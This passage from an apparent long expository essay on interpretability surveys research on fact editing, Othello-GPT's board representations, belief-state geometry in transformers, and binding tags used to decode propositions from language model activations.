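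The residual stream helps explain this result. Every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit at one layer can add enough "Rome" to outweigh a "Paris" that comes from elsewhere. ROME also searches for a value that will force the new answer. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can determine the model's answer about the tower, but not that the layer held the original fact. The original fact may still be in the weights, outweighed by the edit.

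Location can still matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2025) compared editing the components that retrieve a fact about a subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, with editing components chosen for their effect on the output. Edits confined to the retrieval components held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question, and were harder to reverse by retraining. Causal tracing's failure to predict good edits may therefore come from what it measures rather than from facts being equally present everywhere.

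Researchers have also made progress on the question about Clouseau, at least for activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they found activation patterns representing Texas in the steps leading to that answer. When they replaced these with patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" at the same time. So there was a fact about how the model reached this one answer, which is that it used both routes. The experiment didn't show where the weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

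## A game-playing network whose board was first read in the wrong terms

A network can store a fixed fact, such as that Dallas is in Texas, in its weights, but it has to track the position in a board game in its activations, because the position changes with every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the game Othello and looked for a representation of the board inside it. They found one, but concluded that its encoding was complicated. Other researchers then found a much simpler encoding by changing the question they asked about each square.

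### A network that saw only moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own color, and the trapped discs change color. A move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can flip many times, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to tell the current color of the disc there.

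The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, about 25 million weights and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square outside the middle four. Every token starts as a random vector, so the network begins with no information that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Each version's task was to predict the next move from the moves so far.

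The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on test games was still 0.02 percent.

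Legal play alone is weak evidence that a network represents the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picked columns at random would move legally in more than 99 percent of positions without keeping track of the board. Random moves are illegal far more often in Othello, but the example shows why Li and colleagues had to look at the activations.

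### Reading the squares and changing them

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. They got the correct labels from a short program that replays the moves. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 percent at every layer, and similar probes on an untrained network did only a little worse, at about 27 percent.

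The researchers then tried nonlinear probes, which pass the activations through a hidden layer. The error rate fell to 1.7 percent at the best layer. A nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, so it might have worked out the board from traces of the moves. But the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 percent on the untrained network, which suggests that most of the computation happened in the trained network rather than in the probe.

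To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black, then let the network continue. Later layers also draw on activations that still reflect the old board and can partly undo the change, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each later layer. If the network uses its record of E6 to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

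The network's predictions mostly matched the altered board. Li and colleagues compared its top predictions with the legal moves on that board and counted both missing and wrong moves. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On altered boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the legal moves for those positions, because it had never seen a game that led to them.

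### Whose disc is it?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought the result was real but found the method suspiciously powerful. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the expectation that networks represent features as directions that a linear probe should be able to find. While examining individual neurons, Nanda noticed one in layer 5 that responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed.

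The pattern is easier to understand in terms of whose turn it is than in terms of black and white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, and in both cases D1 belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, while E2 belongs to the player about to move. Labeling discs "mine" and "theirs" is sensible for the network because it has to predict moves for both sides. If every disc changes color and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so with these labels one set of rules works for both players.

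*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, theirs or empty. They reached up to 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes using black and white and 98.7 percent for the nonlinear probes. Interventions also became simpler. To change a disc from theirs to mine, the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position, about as well as the earlier method. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

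### Why color defeats a linear probe

The reason is algebraic. For an occupied square, let *o* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is, and let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then *c* = *o* × *t*.

| Owner (*o*) | Turn (*t*) | Color (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| mine, +1 | black, +1 | black, +1 |
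| mine, +1 | white, −1 | white, −1 |
| theirs, −1 | black, +1 | white, −1 |
| theirs, −1 | white, −1 | black, +1 |

A linear probe that takes *o* and *t* as inputs computes *ao* + *bt* + *d*, where *a*, *b* and *d* are fixed numbers, and classifies the disc as black if the total is positive. In the two rows where the disc is black, the totals are *a* + *b* + *d* and −*a* − *b* + *d*. Both must be positive, and they add up to 2*d*, so *d* must be positive. In the two rows where the disc is white, the totals are *a* − *b* + *d* and −*a* + *b* + *d*. Both must be negative, and they also add up to 2*d*, so *d* must be negative. Since *d* can't be both, no choice of *a*, *b* and *d* works for all four rows.

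Network A, the 1990 network that judged claims about animals, needed hidden units for a similar reason. A nonlinear probe also has hidden units, and it needs only two to compute the absolute value in *c* = |*o* + *t*| − 1. The sum *o* + *t* is 2 or −2 when the disc is black and 0 when it is white. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probes had learned to combine ownership and turn in roughly this way.

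The same algebra explains the failed probes' scores. About 53 percent of the squares in the test positions were empty, and a linear probe can detect emptiness. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the rest would be right about 76 percent of the time. The linear black-and-white probes scored just under 80 percent when Li and colleagues measured them and about 75 percent when Nanda and colleagues did, so they were probably detecting which squares were occupied but little about their color.

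It also predicts that a linear probe should work if it is trained only on positions with black to move, because *t* is then always +1 and color and ownership coincide. Nanda tried this and got nearly perfect accuracy. The probe also worked reasonably well on white's turns once Nanda reversed its answers.

### What the failed probe had shown

Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way." Their linear probes had tested only whether the network stored each disc's color along a direction of its own. If it had, a linear probe would have found that direction, so the failure showed that this network had none. The network could still have had a simple code for the board, and a researcher who had stopped at linear probes might have concluded that it didn't represent the board at all.

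Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black or white" and "mine or the opponent's", so both sets of labels carry the same information about the discs. But the network explicitly represents "the disc on E6 is mine", while an observer can work out "the disc on E6 is black" from that state and the turn. Nanda and colleagues found further signs of this in the attention mechanism, where some parts attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since black and white seem the obvious labels to anyone looking at a board.

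Nanda reports that, before the result was known, the researcher Chris Olah predicted a simpler linear code beneath the nonlinear one, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, expected the code to be truly nonlinear. There is not always a single right way to describe a code. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, but the second is more natural because the law of gravity uses the square.

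Reading the board as "mine" and "theirs" may still not fully describe how the network represents it. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, and these directions don't show that "C4 is mine" and "C4 is empty" concern the same square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe made of reusable parts. It has a vector *r* for each square and a vector *f* for each label, and it turns the activations into a matrix *B* that records which label goes with which square. The probe scores each combination as *r*ᵀ*Bf* and chooses the highest-scoring label for each square.

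This probe was 99 percent accurate with 57,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,000 in the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85 percent, so the parts capture something that general compression misses. The square vectors also partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60 percent of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbors on the board, a much higher share than in control experiments. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network builds its board from these parts. Decoding a claim from parts also doesn't show whether the network encodes it as a proposition.

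### Other networks and other rules

Later studies suggest that other networks trained on Othello also represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" work even on an Othello network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Their evidence is less direct than a probe for each square, because it comes from how often the models' moves are legal and how closely their internal features match one another.

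In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two sets of Othello rules at once, so the same list of moves could lead to different boards. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. Directions found for ordinary Othello changed the network's internal board in this variant almost as well as directions found for the variant itself.

They also trained a network on ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of board directions looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means identical. Applying a single rotation to one set at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure gave only 0.68 for random directions. The network had therefore learned much the same board code for both sets of names. A researcher who compared the directions one by one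 would have missed this, much as Li and colleagues missed the discs with linear probes.

### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to use separate rules for particular squares, whereas a person following a game would keep one picture of the board and apply the same few rules everywhere on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding of a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. The rule is only approximate. If D4 is empty, the player has captured nothing along that line, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

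Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of questions such as whether E2 is mine, to predict how strongly the neuron responds. Trees with at most four questions in a row predicted the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its performance.

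A finer test gave a more mixed result. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or because of a row, and Singh and colleagues switched off only the neurons that their trees linked to one such pattern. Outside the central sixteen squares, this nearly eliminated the move's probability in 7.7 percent of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.76 percent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons' effect clearly depends on the pattern. But in most positions the network still gave the move some probability without them, so it must have other ways of recognizing the move. Singh and colleagues also point to Maar's *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, which identified mechanisms for carrying changes of ownership from one move to the next that don't fit this kind of rule.

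These findings are compatible with a board representation. Many local rules could update a shared record of the squares, and many others could use that record to pick out legal moves. The interventions show that the record affects the predictions, whatever mechanism produces the record. The local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in the general form found in a rulebook.

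The network also doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often finds the legal moves before the layer where the complete board becomes readable. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough. Yet changing a square in these positions still changed the predictions as expected, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

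The network's play gets less reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 percent at move 58. The board probes also become less accurate near the end, but nobody has shown that a misread square causes the illegal moves.

How well a network tracks the board depends heavily on its training data. A network that tracks the board should treat two games alike if they reach the same position. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of 2024 results by Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on championship games failed this test. It accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid.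 The network trained on random games performed much better.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what Othello networks carry over to a new task. They gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and looked at how it labeled other games. A network that relied on the board would give two games the same label if they ended in the same position, and often different labels if they didn't. Instead, the networks tended to give the same label to positions with the same legal next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this tendency to training, which directly rewards whatever helps predict the next token.

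This limits how belief-like the board states are. A belief should be usable for more than one purpose. The state "E6 is mine" clearly affects the network's choice of legal moves, but the 2025 results suggest that when the network learns something new about a position, it relies less on the individual squares than on the moves they allow.

### What Othello made easy

Li and colleagues could list all 192 claims they were looking for, one for each of the three possible labels on each of the 64 squares. A short program can mark every claim true or false after each move. Because the network played almost perfectly, they also had good reason to assume that its internal board usually matched the real one, so they could use the true position as a record of what the network believed the position to be.

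Researchers studying a language model have no such list, and they can't assume the model is right about everything they test. Nanda warns that Othello is a far simpler world than the one language describes and that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than the game requires. When the linear probes failed, there were only a few other ways to describe a disc, and researchers could immediately see which one worked by checking against the true board. If a probe for a language model's representation of democracy fails, nobody knows how many other descriptions are left to try.

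## Beliefs stored as points in a space of probabilities

The moves of an Othello game determine the position on the board, so a network that tracks the game perfectly is never uncertain about it. Most evidence is less conclusive. Someone who hears footsteps upstairs may think it is probably Ann and possibly Bob. A network that predicts well in such cases needs degrees of belief, and these may look nothing like sentences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted what shape such beliefs should form in a transformer's activations, and then found that shape.

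### Updating a belief about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process is a random process that is always in one of several states. At each step, it produces a token and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state from them.

Suppose the process has two states, A and B, and the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. The process then produces a token that has a probability of 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.45 and 0.10, and divides both by their sum, 0.55. The probability of A rises to about 0.82. If the process then stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, the probability that it is in A at the next step is 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.182, or about 0.75.

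A single formula covers both steps. Write the observer's probabilities as a row of numbers *η*. For each token *x* there is a matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* produces *x* and moves to state *j*. The new belief is

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*. In the example the matrix has the rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.415, 0.135), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.75, 0.25).

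With three states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that the process is in one state, and at the center, all three states are equally likely. The closer a point is to the side opposite a corner, the lower the probability of that corner's state.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues' main process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state produces its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

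An ideal observer starts at the center of the triangle. If the first token is A, the belief moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would raise the probability of state A to 0.97, whereas a B would move the belief to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Seeing an A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle closer to A's corner, and the other tokens do the same for their corners. Each further token maps these triangles onto still smaller ones, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at ever smaller scales.

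The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences, without giving it any information about states or probabilities. They then ran it on every possible sequence up to its maximum input length, calculated the ideal observer's belief *b* for each one, and fitted a linear map from the activations *a* to the beliefs, *b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*. A plot of the mapped activations from the last layer showed the fractal, including much of its fine detail.

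The map has only 195 adjustable numbers with which to place thousands of sequences, so it can't produce just any picture. A map fitted to 20 percent of the sequences placed the other 80 percent about as accurately. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the best map put every point near the center. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

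The ideal observer lets researchers calculate which mistakes a good predictor should make and check whether the network makes them. For example, if a process in state B happens to produce an A, the ideal observer favors state A, which is wrong but justified by the evidence. In the Othello studies, researchers had only the true board and had to assume that the network's board matched it.

### More than the next token

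Mess3 has a weakness as a test. The probability that its next token is A always equals about 0.66 times the probability of state A, plus 0.11, and the same holds for B and C. A triangle of beliefs is therefore also a triangle of next-token predictions, which the network has to compute anyway for its task.

In Shai and colleagues' other process, RRXOR, many of an observer's possible beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities. The process produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. The observer also has to work out where in the cycle the sequence is, which makes 36 possible beliefs in all.

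The network stored these beliefs at separate points. The distances between ideal beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the network's points, while the distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 percent. So the network represents information that matters only for later tokens, even though it was trained only to predict the next one.

For RRXOR, however, the linear fit failed in every individual layer and succeeded only on the activations of all layers combined, so a researcher who looked for the belief one layer at a time would have missed it. Shai and colleagues expected the last layer to lose some of the distinctions between beliefs, since its output only has to predict the next token. Attention can still use those distinctions at later tokens, because each layer receives what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. A linear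 code is also not necessary, since Rick Goldstein had set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without one.

### How attention approximates the update

The update formula processes tokens one at a time because each belief depends on the previous one. Attention combines all earlier tokens at once, so it can't follow the formula directly. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 to see what attention does instead.

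Attention starts from the belief of an observer who has seen no tokens. For each earlier token, it adds the change that would occur in this belief if the observer had seen only that token. These corrections shrink by a fixed factor with each step back, because the process may have changed state since the token appeared.

In one version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and each state produces its own token with probability 0.6. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 0.15. After two As, the sum is 0.75, close to the exact answer of 0.73. After a long run of As, though, the sum approaches 0.93 while the exact answer approaches only 0.82, because each token's correction in the sum doesn't depend on the other tokens.

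Piotrowski and colleagues examined the activations just after attention and found the pattern that these sums predict. It is also a fractal, but visibly different from the ideal one. The small network that follows attention then bends it into nearly the ideal shape.

Their theory also predicted when one attention head, a single copy of the attention mechanism, would not be enough. If the process usually leaves its current state, an A one step back is evidence against state A now, while an A two steps back is evidence for it. The corrections therefore have to alternate in sign, which one head can't produce because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head formed an incomplete triangle and made worse predictions. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

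### Whether the network uses the point

All of this comes from reading activations. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network uses these representations to update beliefs. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to change the original Mess3 network's belief. They chose a new point in the triangle, altered the activations just enough for a probe to output that point, and checked whether the network's next-token probabilities changed to those implied by the new belief.

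| Probe | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear fit | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Fit with a penalty on large coefficients | 0.0040 | 0.002 |

The figures are mean squared errors. The ordinary fit, the kind the 2024 study used, recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions barely changed the predictions. Using the penalized fit's directions instead changed the predictions mostly as intended, although the triangle it produced was visibly distorted.

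In simplified form, a probe's coefficient for a direction is *cov* / (*var* + *λ*/*n*), where *var* is how much the activations vary along that direction, *cov* is how closely this variation follows the belief, *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a very large coefficient if that variation happens to follow the belief. One such direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the ordinary probe's weight, even though the network did not use it. The penalty keeps these coefficients small.

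The picture of the fractal therefore showed that the information was present, but the directions used to draw it were the wrong ones to change. The penalized probe is good evidence that the network uses a state close to the predicted one, although Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by how well the interventions worked. They also intervened at the last step before the output, on a process whose beliefs and next-token predictions carry the same information, so they may have changed either a belief about hidden states or only a forecast of the next token. An equivalent test on RRXOR would help settle this.

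### Many beliefs at once

A triangle needs only two dimensions, but the number of dimensions grows with the number of corners. Shai and colleagues note that a network that used one corner for every possible position in a board game would need far more dimensions than its residual stream has, so it would have to compress the representation.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found one way networks do this. They ran five hidden processes side by side and gave each combination of the five outputs its own token, 432 in all, so that nothing in the vocabulary showed there were five processes. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activations, and the five beliefs lay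 in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Networks with ample room for the joint belief also stored the five beliefs separately.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who doesn't know which tokens are random must trust or distrust the evidence about all five processes together. This links the beliefs, so storing them separately loses information. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training. Where the noise was heavy, they later used more and recovered some of the lost accuracy. This suggests that transformers tend to split a situation into parts even when the split is slightly wrong, which is encouraging for reading beliefs one at a time.

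### Tests in language models

A small network can learn the rules of one process during training, but a language model given a new process in its prompt has to learn the rules while tracking the state. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, sequences of up to about 2,000 tokens from such processes, without any further training. Probes recovered a noisy version of the triangle. Replacing part of the activations with those from a different sequence shifted the model's predictions towards ones that suited that sequence.

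The probes and interventions did not always agree. For a process whose state was hard to infer, probes read the belief well in the first few layers, but replacing even the whole activation vector in those layers did not change the predictions as expected. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the interventions failed entirely although the probes were accurate. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models don't carry out the full Bayesian update. The models seem instead to learn a rule for predicting from the last few tokens. Such a rule can stay close to the ideal belief because older tokens usually matter less. A triangle in the activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the model tracks a hidden state.

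A network can also keep the information in a belief state but stop using it for some tasks. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on processes with two hidden variables, then trained them further to make decisions that depended on only one. In one version of this training, whatever the next token revealed about the other variable stayed 98 percent as readable as before, but the decisions responded to that variable only 15 percent as strongly. The network still used it to predict tokens, so if a belief is a state that guides what a system does, this one had largely stopped guiding decisions but still guided prediction.

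Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden state. While a language model wrote ordinary documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, determined by a hidden Markov process. A new network trained on the documents tracked the hidden state. The state it represented as most likely was correct 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been made. Jerpelea did not test whether the network used this information.

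Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for naturally occurring triangles, or their equivalents with more corners, in Gemma-2-9B. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The search found 13 groups of features that might together trace out such a shape. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, at least for some of the text. Only one of the five, whose corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person writing, also did well when Levinson pushed the model from corner to corner. It is a promising lead for now, but it scored 0.42 on that test, compared with 0.36 for a group of features picked at random.

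Some of these beliefs lie on curved surfaces rather than in flat triangles. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes this in language models that read a series of numbers and estimate the numbers' average and spread. Pushing the activations in a straight line can move them off the surface and distort the belief.

### Sentences and points

If "probably" means with a probability above one half, the sentence "the process is probably in state A" is true of every point in a smaller triangle at A's corner, which covers a quarter of the whole triangle. The point (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) lies there. At that point, it is also true that B is more likely than C and that the process is almost certainly not in C. No claim has its own separate part of the point, and raising the probability of A requires lowering that of B or C. The network explicitly represents the three probabilities, and an observer can work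 out the sentences from them.

Translating a point into sentences is easy, because a log of the kind Chalmers proposes could list each state with its probability and lose nothing. Translating sentences into a point is harder, because sentences can leave some probabilities unspecified. "The process is not in state A" is compatible with any division of the remaining probability between B and C, but a point specifies exactly one.

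Turning the probabilities into a list of accepted claims also causes trouble. Suppose a network tracks two independent processes and gives each a probability of 0.7 of being in state A. The list would include "the first is in A" and "the second is in A", but not "both are in A", because the probability of that is only 0.49. A decoder that reported only "true" or "false" would appear to have found incoherent beliefs, although the probabilities are consistent.

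Even "state A" is partly the researcher's choice, because infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same tokens. A predictor needs only what the past implies about future tokens. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), by Riechers, Elliott and Shai, shows that for some processes, networks find representations that need far fewer dimensions than any list of probabilities over hidden states. These representations use the mathematics of quantum systems. They also consist of points, but the coordinates need not be probabilities. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) accordingly requires more than the right geometry as evidence that a network has separate states. The proposed states must also follow one another as the process predicts, and changing them must have the expected effects.

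Splitting a belief into perpendicular subspaces gives a network reusable parts, since each subspace can take any value regardless of the others' values. But it provides no way for the arrangement of the parts to matter. For example, a network could have one subspace for whether Ann is helping Bob and another for whether Bob is helping Ann, but nothing in that code would show that both concern the same two people.

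## Decoding whole propositions from bound concepts

A list of active concepts isn't enough to distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans", as in Chalmers's example. The same problem arises in harmless text, such as "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Japan." A language model's active concepts would include Greg, Laura, Italy and Japan, but the list would be the same if Greg lived in Japan and Laura in Italy. To distinguish the two cases, the model has to mark which person goes with which country. Researchers call this binding, and they can now read and change it in simple passages.

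### Listing the active concepts

The best-known tool for listing a model's active concepts is the sparse autoencoder, which Levinson used to search for triangles of beliefs. It is a separate network that learns to reproduce the activation vectors it is given. Its middle layer is very large, but training keeps almost all the units in that layer at zero. Each unit has its own direction in the original activations, so the autoencoder describes a vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

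Chalmers discusses *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at any time. One unit responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that unit in the model, its responses kept returning to the bridge. Just over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own units. But other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate unit, and slightly under half of all units seemed interpretable when the researchers used Claude to interpret them.

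Running an autoencoder on every token would produce a log of active features without anyone having to choose beforehand which ones to look for. Chalmers sees this as a step towards thought logging, but the log would list features rather than beliefs. A unit for sycophancy may be active because the model is flattering someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery. One unit seems to mark computer code as unsafe, which is close to a complete claim, but a network can't have a unit for every claim. Sixty names and sixteen countries give 960 possible claims about who lives where. A network that reuses its parts needs only 76 concepts and some way of linking them to represent all of these claims.

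### Tags that link a person to a place

Researchers could decode some complete claims before they understood how models link concepts together. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained linear probes on two language models, BART and T5, to read the current properties and relations of things in a text, such as whether a chest contains a key. Changing the activations changed the models' output in predictable ways. But as Chalmers notes, standard probes of this kind must be trained separately for each claim and make no use of the claim's parts.

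Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for the representations that link entities to their attributes. They gave models short passages, such as one in which Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob lived in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. Because the pairings were arbitrary, the model had to represent them in its activations and could not recall them from its weights.

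Their hypothesis was that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the activations for both members of the pair:

- Alice's activations = *f*(Alice) + *b*₁, and France's = *g*(France) + *c*₁
- Bob's activations = *f*(Bob) + *b*₂, and Thailand's = *g*(Thailand) + *c*₂

Here *f* and *g* give the part that identifies the person or country, while *b* and *c* give the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model would search for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

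To test this, they estimated the difference *b*₂ − *b*₁ by subtracting the first name's activations from the second's and averaging over many passages to cancel out the particular names. Adding this difference to Alice's activations and subtracting it from Bob's should swap their tags without changing who they are. A LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights matched people to the right cities at least 99 percent of the time before the swap and at most 1 percent of the time after it. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model had switched the pairs.

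Swapping the countries' tags had nearly the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent, which is hard to explain if the swaps only damaged the activations, since further damage would not restore accuracy. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

The tags also work across subjects. Feng and Steinhardt erased them from passages about three people, which reduced the model's accuracy to about 30 percent, roughly chance. Adding tags taken from passages about colored shapes raised it to 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for tags from the original kind of passage. They found tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

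*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in experiments on nine models and ten tasks, retrieval by a pair's place in the sequence worked well near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable in the middle, where models depended more on two other mechanisms. A decoder built around one kind of tag may therefore work on two sentences but fail on a long list.

### Assembling the proposition

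In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the tags to decode whole propositions from Tulu-2-13b, a model with 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. Their method works as follows for the passage about Greg and Laura.

1. A name probe examines the activations at each token. It has one direction for every name it knows, and it outputs the name whose direction fits best, or nothing if none fits well enough. Here it outputs "Greg" at one token and "Laura" at another.
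2. A country probe does the same for countries and outputs "Italy" and "Japan".
3. For each country, the decoder compares the country's tag with each person's. Italy's tag is closer to Greg's, and Japan's is closer to Laura's.
4. The decoder outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Japan).

The probe direction for "Italy" is the average of the activations that carry "Italy" minus the average over all the countries. With further probes for foods and occupations, the decoder has 131 directions, and together with the tags they cover 4,260 possible claims.

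Step 3 depends on knowing which part of the activations carries the tags. Feng and colleagues first erased the tags by moving each pair of them to its midpoint, after which the model had to guess between the two countries. They then considered small changes, *x* to the first name's activations and *y* to the first country's, with opposite changes for the second pair. If *x* and *y* work as matching tags, the model can pair people with countries again, and the average probability of the right answer, *F*(*x*, *y*), rises above one half. The matrix

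*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x*∂*y*

measures this effect for all combinations of directions at once. The 50 strongest directions were enough. Swapping two people's activations within these 50 dimensions swapped their countries, even in passages with three people, although the researchers had found the dimensions using passages with only two.

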